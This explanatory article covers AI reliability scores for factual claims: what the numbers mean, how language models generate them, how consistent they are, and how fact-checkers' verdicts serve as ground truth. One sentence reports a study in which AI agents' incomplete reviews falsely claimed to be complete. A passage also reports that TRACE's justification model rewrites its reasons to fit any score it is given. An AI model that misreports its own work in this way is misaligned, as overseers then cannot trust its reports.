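# AI reliability scores for factual claims: accuracy, calibration and the justifications that come with them

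## What does a reliability score measure?

An AI reliability score is a number, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, that an AI system gives a claim, an article or a news source to rate how far people can rely on it as factual. Many of these systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions and summarise documents. The score often comes with a justification, the text a model writes to explain it. Some systems give a verdict, such as true, false or half true, instead of a score, and some give both.

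Veracity is an open-source fact-checker from the Montreal AI institute Mila. *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a tool for people who have to judge claims on their own now that large social media platforms are cutting their moderation teams. A user enters a claim on a page that looks like a messaging app. The model either relies on its training or first searches the web and reads the results. The screen then shows a score from 0% to 100%, a message that puts the score into words and advises for or against sharing the claim, the model's reasoning, and a summary of the sources with their average credibility. This average describes the websites rather than the claim. According to Veracity AI's *How the AI works*, it comes from a database that rates whole web domains.

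Curtis and colleagues call Veracity the first tool of its kind to score the reliability of a user's claim and ask the model to justify the score. Their paper demonstrates a design but does not test whether the scores are right. According to IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026), the tool is now open to the public, and in May 2026 the Canadian Senate added it to the resources that senators and their staff use to assess claims.

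If a senator's assistant pastes in a claim and gets 70%, it is unclear what the 70% measures. Curtis and colleagues define 0% as "completely unreliable or false" and 100% as "completely reliable or true", so each definition combines two different ideas, reliability and truth. The page for users gives the range as "very likely false to very likely true", which describes a probability. The developers more or less agree on the two ends of the scale but don't define the middle, where users most need to know what the number means.

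### What the number could mean

Perhaps the most natural way to read a reliability score is as a probability. The claim is either true or false, the evidence does not settle which, and a score of 70% means the claim has a 70% chance of being true. Anyone can test such scores by collecting many claims that scored 70% and counting how many were true. If about 70% were, and the same holds at other levels, the scores are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

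A degree of truth is different from a probability. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, sorts statements into six ratings from True down to Pants on Fire. Half True means that a statement is "partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context". The ratings between the two extremes do not express doubt, since the fact-checkers may know everything there is to know about a statement they rate Half True. More evidence would tend to move a probability towards 0 or 100, but it would not change the rating of a well-researched half-truth.

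Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. In fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degree of A and the degree of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* points out that probabilities don't work this way. In general, the probability of "A and B" can't be calculated from the probabilities of A and B alone. If you toss one coin, "it lands heads" and "it lands tails" each have a probability of 50%, and the chance of both is 0. If you toss two coins, "the first lands heads" and "the second lands heads" also have a probability of 50% each, but the chance of both is 25%.

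For a longer text, the score may simply be the fraction of its statements that pass a check. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses a "trust score" of this type for AI-written scientific reasoning and tests whether it can serve as the probability that a model's answer is correct. On 484 test items, 81% of them correct, the fraction was overconfident, with an average gap of about 11 percentage points between score and observed accuracy. It still did better than the models' own stated confidence. On 958 items that had both numbers, the gap was about 9 points for the fraction and 14 for the stated confidence. The fraction of supported statements can therefore be a decent estimate of a probability, but someone has to check that it is. It also gives trivial and crucial statements equal weight, so a text with nine correct background facts and one fatal error scores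 90%.

Other scores rate the source of a claim. NewsGuard, a company whose analysts rate news sites, scores outlets out of 100 on nine journalistic criteria and excludes sites that score below 60 from its inventory of more than 12,000. An outlet's score doesn't establish whether a particular claim is true, because good outlets sometimes print false claims and bad ones can still report facts correctly. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) reserves "credibility" for sources and "reliability" for content. Its system, which scores web text from 0.1 to 1.0, is intended to measure reliability.

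TRACE's training labels complicate this. Each label started as a weighted average of ratings of the article's outlet from three services, including NewsGuard. To get lower scores, the team deliberately damaged articles and multiplied the outlet's rating by an estimate of how much information survived. When a program replaced words with their opposites, the estimate was 40%, so an article from an outlet rated 0.9 was labelled 0.36, though an article whose meaning has been reversed may simply be false. Undamaged articles kept their outlet's rating regardless of their content. Chandra and colleagues list this as a limitation, and give the example of labelling every BBC article 0.9.

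A score may also predict the rating an expert would give. Developers may not describe it that way, but to test a score they need a ground truth, the labels they will treat as correct, and those labels usually come from fact-checkers, such as PolitiFact, or other experts. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), several of whom later helped build Veracity, had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate statements from 0, "definitively false", to 100, "definitively true". To compare these ratings with fact-checkers' verdicts, they had to choose a threshold separating false from true. The best threshold on their tuning data was 71, well above the midpoint of 50, so a statement that GPT-4 rated 65 counted as false. Moving the threshold from 50 to 71 raised accuracy on fresh statements from 64.9% to 68.2%. GPT-4's scale evidently differed from the fact-checkers', even though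 both ran from false to true.

Finally, the number may describe the model's confidence in its own verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants a fact-checking screen with a verdict of True or False and, separately, a percentage for the system's certainty. They calculated the percentage from how evenly the model spread its probability between the two verdicts. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines an "internal certainty" that reaches its maximum of 1 when the two most likely next words in the model's output both point to the same verdict, whichever verdict that is.

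### Low scores and middling scores

Readers can misinterpret a score if they confuse the probability that a claim is true with confidence in the verdict. If the score is a probability, a truth score of 5% means a 95% chance that the claim is false, which is a confident verdict rather than an uncertain one. For a probability *p*, the confidence in the likelier verdict is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. It is highest at both ends of the scale and lowest at 50%. A screen like the one Warren and colleagues used would show the same claim as "False" with a certainty of around 95%. If the screen left out the word "False", a reader could think the claim was almost certainly true.

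A score of 50% is harder to interpret because it can mean that the claim is half true, that the evidence for and against is balanced, or that nobody could rate the claim as it stands. Pelrine and colleagues give "The senator said the earth is flat" as an example of the last case, since it doesn't identify the senator. Their three annotators reviewed 1,957 PolitiFact statements and found 449 impossible to evaluate and another 581 hard, mostly because context was missing. When the team told GPT-4 to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or lacked context, it did so 906 times, and 658 of those answers were for the impossible or hard statements. PolitiFact had rated only 147 of the 1,957 statements Half True, so most of the 0.5 answers were for statements with other ratings.

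Veracity's developers seem aware of the problem, at least in how they word its results. IVADO reports that the tool avoids calling a claim "completely false" and instead indicates that it found no way to check the claim, that the sources it found are weak, or that the claim is likely to be wrong. A user who looks only at the percentage cannot tell these three situations apart.

### One claim, six numbers

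To illustrate the differences, suppose a news site with a rating of 90 out of 100 published this invented claim: "Canberra is the capital of Australia and has more inhabitants than Sydney." The part about the capital is certainly true, and the part about the population is certainly false, since Sydney has around ten times as many inhabitants.

| What the number means | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
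| Probability that the claim is true | 0% | "And" requires both parts to be true |
| Share of its parts that are supported | 50% | One part out of two |
| Degree of truth | 0% or 50% | The weaker part decides, or the two parts average out |
| Rating an expert would give | perhaps 60% | Half True, if PolitiFact's six ratings sit at equal distances from 0 to 100 |
| Trustworthiness of the source | 90% | The site's rating, whatever it prints |
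| Confidence in the verdict "false" | 100% | Nothing about the claim is in doubt |

These numbers measure different things about the same sentence, so none of them is a mistake, and a better model would not bring them closer together.

The Half True in the table has a real precedent. *Half-truths fill the air* (Adair, 2012) describes a campaign ad for Barack Obama which said that Mitt Romney and Paul Ryan, the Republican candidates for president and vice president, had both backed proposals to outlaw abortion even in cases of rape or incest. This was true of Ryan but not of Romney, and PolitiFact rated the ad Half True. As a single statement about both men, it was false. If a system had estimated a 2% probability that the statement was true, that estimate would have been defensible, but a test against PolitiFact's ratings would have counted it as a large error.

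### Three tests

When a reliability score comes with a written justification, there are three things to check: whether the score is right, whether the justification supports it, and whether the justification reports what led the system to give that score. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Developers can't tell whether a score is wrong until they decide which of the six meanings they intend. They can check a probability for calibration, but they need graded judgements from experts to check a degree of truth and an independent assessment of the source to check a source rating.

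A justification is coherent if, read on its own, it supports the score beside it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a rule for checking this in its instructions to a model that audits scores from 0 to 10. A score and its explanation pass if the score is a reasonable numerical summary of what the explanation describes. They fail if the explanation describes something materially different, contradicts the score, is missing, or is too vague to justify any score. If the score for the Canberra claim is read as a probability, 5% next to "Sydney has far more inhabitants" passes, and 95% next to the same sentence fails. But 95% next to "Canberra is the capital and has overtaken Sydney in population" also passes, although that explanation is false. The auditor can apply the rule without knowing anything about Australia, so coherence cannot show that a score is correct.

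An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the score, and nobody can establish this by reading the text alone. If the 5% came entirely from the poor rating of a website in the search results, the sentence about Sydney would still be true and relevant, but it would not be the reason for the score. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen job applicants, has the same limit. It checks whether a model's stated reasons are consistent with the applicant's résumé, and notes that this does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

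TRACE shows how much coherence and faithfulness can differ. One model produces the score, then a separate model receives the text and the score and writes bullet points to justify it. When Chandra and colleagues altered the score before it reached the second model, for instance from 0.3 to 0.8, the justification shifted to fit the altered score in 89% of cases. They offer this as evidence that the two components are aligned, and it is good evidence of coherence. But it also means that the second model will usually justify whatever score it receives, and Chandra and colleagues call the justifications post-hoc descriptions. In Veracity, the same model supplies both the score and the reasoning, so there is no visible separation between the two. But the model generates the score directly instead of calculating it with an equation, as Veracity AI explains to users, so nobody can check the reasoning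 against a formula.

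## How does a language model produce the score?

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software that runs the model then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the probabilities for the next one.

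A model that rates a claim 70 has usually also assigned some probability to 60 and 80. Scoring methods differ mainly in what text comes before the number and in whether developers use those other probabilities.

### A number alone, or an analysis first

The simplest method is to put the claim into a fixed instruction that asks for a number. Pelrine and colleagues got their GPT-4 ratings this way, telling the model to reply with only the score. GPT-4 gave no usable score for 69 of the 1,267 statements in one test set. One of the researchers read all 69 and found that they lacked the context anyone would need to judge them. Some were just PolitiFact headings, such as "On redistricting".

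Developers can also ask for an analysis before the score. Pelrine and colleagues wrote a prompt for this, which *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (Rivera, Godbout and colleagues, 2024) calls "Explain-Score". It uses the same scale from 0 to 100, but tells the model not to state a score until it has "presented a thorough analysis" and not to begin its response with a number. The model has to put a vertical bar between the analysis and the score so that a program can find the number at the end.

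The order of the analysis and the score matters because the model computes each probability from the text so far. Suppose it analyses the claim that Canberra has more inhabitants than Sydney and writes "Sydney is about ten times as large". That sentence makes a low score more probable. If the score comes first, it can shape the explanation but can't be changed by it. With an analysis-first prompt, the model draws the score from P(score | claim, analysis). With a score-first prompt, it draws the score from P(score | claim) and then the explanation from P(explanation | claim, score). The request for an explanation can still affect a score that comes first, because the request is in the prompt. Many newer models also reason at length before their visible reply, so a score at the top of the reply may come after a long analysis that the user never sees.

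An analysis written before the score can influence it but won't necessarily improve it. With the same version of GPT-4, Pelrine and colleagues got 64.9% accuracy when the analysis came first and 62.9% when the score came first, a small difference that may be partly due to chance. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a model grading short texts from 0 to 2 agreed better with human annotators when it gave the grade before explaining it. Each grade also took about 10 tokens instead of 150.

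Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, offer a reason why an analysis might hurt. They had models grade answers to users' questions, with and without a brief explanation first. When GPT-4o explained first, the typical spread of its probabilities over the possible grades shrank from 0.103 to 0.039, with the grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They interpret this as the model committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty. Both studies are about the quality of texts rather than the truth of claims, so they don't settle which order is better for fact-checking.

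### Averaging over the possible numbers

Instead of taking the number the model writes, developers can read off the probability of every number it could have written and compute a weighted average:

average score = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

Here is an invented example with two claims. For both, the most likely score is 70, with a probability of 50%.

| Possible score | Probability for claim A | Probability for claim B |
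|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 20% |
| 40 | 0% | 30% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 30% | 0% |
| 90 | 20% | 0% |
| Average score | 77 | 49 |

For claim A the average is 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 77. For claim B it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 49. A system that reports only the most likely value shows 70 for both, which hides that the model's other guesses were all higher for A and all lower for B. This could change the advice a user gets. Curtis and colleagues report that Veracity recommends sharing a claim only if it scores above 60%. Under that rule, it would recommend sharing both claims if it used the most likely value, but only A if it used the average.

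Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove the general point that two different sets of probabilities can share a top value and still have different averages. But an average loses information too. It is 50 both when the model puts all its probability on 50 and when it splits the probability evenly between 0 and 100. A system would have to report the spread as well to distinguish these cases.

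In the TrustJudge method, the model scores on a 100-point scale even if the final scale has only 5 points. The method takes the probabilities of the possible scores, rescales them to add up to 1 (because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores), uses them to compute a weighted average score, and converts the result back to the original scale. To test it, Wang, Song and colleagues scored pairs of answers and checked the scores against the same model's choice in a direct comparison of the two answers. With Llama-3.1-70B, the scores conflicted with the choice for 23.3% of pairs under ordinary scoring and 14.9% under TrustJudge. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 28.0% to 22.6%. Some of this improvement may come from breaking ties, because two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

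Still, when the average breaks a tie, it usually seems to favour the better answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi looked at pairs of answers that got equal grades on a 9-point scale when GPT-4o's top value was used. On those pairs, the average was 72% accurate at picking the answer that the benchmark labelled as better, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all their tests, the average beat the top value in 92 of 120 cases.

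A related method is to ask the model a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, used this method to rate the quality of answers and found that most scores were close to 0 or 1. These scores matched graded ratings less well than weighted averages did, which suggests the method would work poorly for partly true claims. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the point where the model would give its rating. Probes helped most when the output probabilities were a poor guide to quality.

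All of these need access to the model's internals or at least to its output probabilities. Companies that offer models over the internet don't expose the internals and don't always provide the probabilities (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025, *TruthTorchLM*).

### Asking several times

If developers can't see the probabilities, they can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly at a temperature above 0. If five runs give 70, 70, 70, 40 and 10, for example, the average is 52. When the model writes only a number, the average of many runs approaches the one developers could have computed from the probabilities, but takes much more computation. Repeated runs have an advantage when the model writes an analysis first, because each run can follow a different line of argument, while the probabilities at the end of a single analysis reflect only that analysis.

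Rivera and colleagues sampled up to ten scores per statement with the Explain-Score prompt and compared six ways of estimating the model's certainty from them. One is the share of runs that give the most frequent score, which is 60% in the example. Another is the average distance from the midpoint of 50, here (20 + 20 + 20 + 10 + 40) / 5 = 22. This distance was the best calibrated of the six, but it also takes its highest possible value when half the runs give 0 and half give 100, as though the model were completely certain.

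Averaging makes scores more repeatable. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. Reliability was 0.748 for a single grade and 0.937 for the five-run average, where 1 would mean that every run agreed. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula, 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748), so it would be the same even if all the grades were wrong in the same direction. If a model wrongly treats Canberra as larger than Sydney, a hundred runs will mostly repeat the mistake.

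### Splitting a text into claims

A single rating for an article or a long answer doesn't show which parts are wrong, so many systems have a model break the text into atomic claims, which each contain one piece of information. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "He was born there" becomes "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii". The system then looks up evidence for each claim, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total.

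FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, established this method. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that FActScore's way of extracting facts is specific to biographies. SAFE, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, replaced a fixed body of evidence with web search. In the version that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses, a model runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each claim. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, so an opinion doesn't lower the score for lack of evidence. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips some searches when the model is already confident, and reads longer passages of the documents it retrieves.

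If a score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, a text can get 100% by repeating one true fact. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) therefore uses a measure from SAFE that also counts how much of the expected content the text covers. If a text makes five claims, four of them supported, and a complete answer would contain ten facts, then its precision is 4/5 and its recall is 4/10. Their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53. This measure suits an AI's answer to a question, but not a politician's claim, which has no list of facts it ought to include.

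Splitting a claim can also change its meaning. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example "Facebook post Says series of 11 photos are from the 1918 flu pandemic." FActScore-style splitting weakened the link to the post, which matters because the post could have said this even if it isn't true. A splitting method that kept such attributions made fact-checks 1 to 22 percentage points more accurate than FActScore-style splitting did on all five benchmarks tested. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead checks each part a second time with the whole claim as context. Finer splitting doesn't always help, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that its effect varies with the length of the text and the strength of the model that does the checking.

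Finally, someone has to choose how to combine the results. To compare several of these systems, *DeepFact* (2026) labels a whole sentence contradictory if any of its atomic claims is contradictory. Under that rule, the two-part claim about Canberra is labeled contradictory even though half of it is supported.

### Training a model to score

The methods so far mostly use general-purpose models. The alternative is to train a model on many scored texts to predict their scores. For TRACE, Chandra and colleagues started from an IBM model with about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and trained it on more than 140,000 texts. Each training example contained an instruction, a text and one of 35 possible scores. To score a new text, the model is given the instruction and the text, and outputs a score. The basic version does no searching, so it relies on the text and what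 it learned in training.

The instruction lists criteria such as factual accuracy, logical coherence and transparent evidence, but nobody scored the training texts against them. The training scores came from ratings of news outlets and deliberate damage to articles. The model learns whatever best predicts those scores, which may differ from the listed criteria.

### What each method can measure

A prompt can ask for almost any kind of score, but many prompts don't define the score clearly, and a model may not follow the definition it is given. A developer who wants a probability should ask for the probability that the claim is true, not for a rating of its truthfulness.

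| Method | What the number can mean |
|---|---|
| Number alone, or analysis and then a number | Whatever the prompt defines, if the model follows it |
| Average over probabilities or over several runs | The same as the individual scores |
| Probability of "yes" to "Is this claim true?" | The probability that the claim is true, if it proves calibrated |
| Agreement between runs, or distance from 50 | Confidence in the verdict, whichever verdict that is |
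| Share of atomic claims supported | How much of the text the retrieved evidence backs |
| Trained scoring model | Whatever the training scores measured |

### The same claim twice

A user who enters the same claim twice may get two different scores. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 models rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The most stable models gave their most frequent rating in 70–80% of runs, and the least stable in 40–50%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models gave the same judgement in all three runs for 61.3% of cases on a set of open-ended questions.

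Some 2026 results are more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge eight times whether each of 774 incomplete reviews by AI agents admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed to be complete. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. In *ListQA* (2026), an open model from OpenAI scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times, and 86–90% of the answers got the same score every time. Some of this consistency may come from the tasks, which have more definite answers than rating overall quality does. *ListQA* also shows why developers may not notice when individual scores change. More than one answer in ten changed score between runs, but each model's average moved by no more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

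Verdicts seem to change mostly in close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a system that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once, always where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. Small changes in presentation can also affect verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues had models compare pairs of answers and then swapped the order. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in their preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

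Setting the temperature to 0 hides most of the run-to-run variation. The model's probabilities don't change, but the software now picks the most probable value every time, so claims A and B in the example above would both score 70 on every run. This setting also doesn't protect against the effects of model updates. When Pelrine and colleagues moved a true-or-false prompt from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to the June version, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 56.0%.

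Scores also bunch together. The 12 models that Girrbach and colleagues tested gave equal ratings to about 43–69% of answer pairs on a 5-point scale, and to 23–48% on a 10-point scale, even though one answer in each pair was supposed to be better. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of cases, and Gemini wrote 100 in 68%. Every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20. These models rated their own answers rather than other people's claims, but if claim scores behave similarly, the difference between 87 and 88 means very little.

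TrustJudge, by contrast, moves to a 100-point scale to get better scores. The results probably differ because TrustJudge averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, while Dai and Wang used the number the model wrote. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two approaches with GPT-4o. Going from 9 points to 99 slightly raised ties between the most probable scores, from 17% to 20% of pairs, but cut ties between rounded averages from 16% to 3%. A finer scale helps if the system uses all the probabilities, but otherwise it mostly adds numbers that the model never writes.

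Even a perfectly repeatable score can be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times each. It compared their scores with those of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human ratings and were on average 23 points too high.

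## What truth are the scores checked against?

Researchers can test scores against fact-checkers' verdicts, comparisons of claims with a set of documents, judgments by paid members of the public, ratings of news outlets, or texts they have deliberately corrupted. Each source of labels suits only some kinds of score. For example, researchers can't use an outlet's rating to test whether a system judges single claims correctly, or a fact-checker's verdict of "Half True" to test whether a probability of 50% was right.

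### Verdicts from fact-checkers

PolitiFact's six levels are True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. The levels are ordered, but the distances between them aren't fixed. A developer can use these ratings to check a score that predicts an expert's rating, or one that measures degree of truth if the developer accepts PolitiFact's idea of what that means. If the score is the probability that a claim is true, the ratings are useful only near the ends of the scale, where the claim is plainly true or plainly false.

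Fact-checking organisations don't always give the same claim the same rating. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used software to match claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, had checked between 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 of Snopes's 11,639 articles had a match. The two sites gave identical ratings in 521 of the 749 cases (69.6%), counting PolitiFact's two lowest ratings as one.

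Lee and colleagues then read the 228 mismatches and found only one real contradiction. In 98 cases, Snopes had used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as Satire. In 57, the software had paired claims that differed in a key detail. In 13, Snopes had rated a claim Unproven and PolitiFact had rated it False, in one example three days later. In the other 59, the two organisations focused on different things. For example, both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022, and both found that they had not. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for members' offices had gone up.

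This is reassuring for readers, but less so for anyone testing a score, because a system that copied Snopes would still get the pay-raise claim wrong by PolitiFact's standard. Excluding the 57 mispaired claims, the two organisations gave identical ratings 75% of the time, or 88% if the cases with extra Snopes categories are also excluded. A system that matches PolitiFact's exact ratings much more often than that may have learned PolitiFact's habits or memorised its published verdicts.

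Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found less agreement between PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had a verdict from both. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Fact checking* puts the overlap at 77 statements, with the same rating for 49 and close ratings for another 22. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), gives a Cohen's κ of 0.52, which Lim considered well below what social scientists accept. This statistic corrects for lucky matches:

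κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. According to Lee and colleagues, Lim's fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less often on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in the same two organisations' verdicts on false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The organisations agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was false. Because the sample contained only false and misleading statements, it provides little evidence about agreement on true ones. Overall, verdicts at the ends of the scale look reliable, while those in the middle depend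 partly on who gave them. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, calls assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and notes that editors' judgement may shift over time.

### Cutting six levels to two

Researchers often split PolitiFact's scale in the middle, counting Half True and everything above it as true. Pelrine and colleagues did this for LIAR, a widely used collection of almost 13,000 PolitiFact statements, and for LIAR-New, which they built themselves.

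| PolitiFact rating | LIAR test set | LIAR-New |
|---|---|---|
| True | 208 | 48 |
| Mostly True | 241 | 99 |
| Half True | 265 | 147 |
| Mostly False | 212 | 237 |
| False | 249 | 1,067 |
| Pants on Fire | 92 | 359 |
| Total | 1,267 | 1,957 |
| Accuracy of always answering "false" | 44% | 85% |
| The same, if Half True counts as false | 65% | 92% |

The last two rows show why an accuracy figure means little without the mix of labels. A system with 80% accuracy on LIAR-New does worse than a program that answers "false" every time. Moving a single rating level across the true/false cutoff also changes the result a lot, and fact-checkers may well disagree about that level.

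The cut also hides how bad an error is. Calling a Pants on Fire claim true counts the same as calling a Mostly False claim true. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) avoids this by numbering five levels from 1 to 5 and squaring the distance between the system's verdict and the fact-checker's. Mistaking False for Mostly False then gives an error of 1, and mistaking it for Mostly True gives an error of 9. This assumes that the levels are equally far apart, but it at least distinguishes small errors from large ones.

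Training on finer truth labels can help even a system that only has to answer true or false. Pelrine and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, once on two labels and once on all six. The six-label version was more accurate on the true-or-false task, scoring 64.7% against 63.5% on LIAR and 75.8% against 69.4% on LIAR-New.

### Claims that nobody can judge as written

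LIAR-New contains 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between late September 2021 and mid-November 2022, each in English and in a French translation. Its most unusual feature is a second label for whether a statement can be judged from its text. The annotators marked 927 statements as possible to judge, in addition to the 581 hard and 449 impossible ones mentioned earlier. A hard statement lacks important context that a reader might be able to find. One of their examples is "Senator X is against the $15 million cut", where a reader may be able to work out which cut is meant. An impossible statement lacks context that nobody can recover, or makes no claim at all.

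PolitiFact could rate all of these because its staff knew who had said what and where. A system that receives only the sentence lacks that information. For the 449 impossible statements, PolitiFact's verdict may be right about the original remark, but the best response to the sentence alone is to decline to answer. Declining earns no credit on an ordinary accuracy test.

The second label can also show when a system gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. The six-label version of RoBERTa was right about 79.4% of the possible statements and 83.6% of the impossible ones. Pelrine and colleagues suspect that it relied on patterns in the dataset that won't carry over to other claims.

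The annotators found this label difficult too. In a first round, they could choose only "possible" or "impossible", and two annotators disagreed on 72 of the 200 statements they both labelled. Their 64% agreement was about the same as Lim's 49 out of 77, but κ was only 0.312 because two people choosing between two labels often agree by luck. The κ formula implies chance agreement of about 48% here and about 24% for Lim's fact-checkers. The team then added the "hard" label and a third annotator and started again. This time, 342 statements still received both "possible" and "impossible" labels, and the annotators settled these cases by rereading and discussing them.

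### Verdicts the model has already seen

Fact-checks are public, so a model may have read the verdict on a claim during training. A high test score may then come from memory. Pelrine and colleagues chose the dates for LIAR-New to avoid this, since most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

They also measured how much a published fact-check reveals about the verdict. When they showed GPT-4 the PolitiFact article about each claim, it scored 98.6 on macro F1, a measure out of 100 that gives true and false claims equal weight. It still scored 90.7 when they removed the final verdict, because the rest of the article points to it. An earlier version of GPT-4 that saw only the claim scored 60.5. A system that searches the web can get the same help if it finds the fact-check there. Such a system may be very useful for claims that someone has already checked, but its test result is weak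 evidence of how well it judges new ones.

LIAR-New's verdicts were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, but current models have probably been trained on them. Chowdhury and colleagues collected 150 statements from January 2024 to January 2025 to avoid this problem, but those are also increasingly likely to be in training data. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new verdicts, and that supply is shrinking. Ryan (2026) reports for the Duke Reporters' Lab that the number of active fact-checking projects fell from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026. In 2025, ten started and more than 30 stopped.

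### Labels based on evidence

Some datasets label how a claim relates to a body of evidence. FEVER labels claims by whether Wikipedia supports them, refutes them or doesn't contain enough information. AVeriTeC uses evidence from the web and, as Chowdhury and colleagues note, has an additional label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a system reads evidence correctly, which matters for any tool that searches before it scores.

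They are less suitable for testing a degree of truth. For example, the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia and has more inhabitants than Sydney is false, but if the evidence covers only the first half, the right label is "not enough information". Chandra and colleagues scored this label as 0.5 when they converted another system's output into reliability scores. Chowdhury and colleagues instead left "unverifiable" answers out of their error measure, arguing that such an answer doesn't belong on a scale of truth. That seems more sensible, but it lets a system improve its average error by answering "unverifiable" to difficult claims, so the number of these answers has to be reported alongside the error.

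### Judgements from a crowd

Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnitude of Truth*, asked 200 paid workers in the United States to rate the truth of PolitiFact claims with any number above zero. A claim that seemed twice as true as another should get twice the number. This technique, called magnitude estimation, comes from research on perception. The workers practised on the lengths of lines, then each searched for evidence and rated eight claims, including one obviously true and one obviously false. Their search engine kept them from finding PolitiFact's own pages, according to a talk by Mizzaro (2025), also called *The Magnitude of Truth*. The study covered 120 claims, 20 from each level of PolitiFact's truth scale, with ten workers per claim.

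One worker's 50 may be another's 5, so the team converted everyone's numbers to a scale from 0 to 5:

converted rating = 5 × (number − worker's lowest number) / (worker's highest number − worker's lowest number)

For a worker whose numbers run from 2 to 102, the conversion turns 2 into 0 and 22 into 1. This makes different workers' numbers comparable, but it destroys the ratios that the technique is supposed to capture, such as 22 being eleven times 2.

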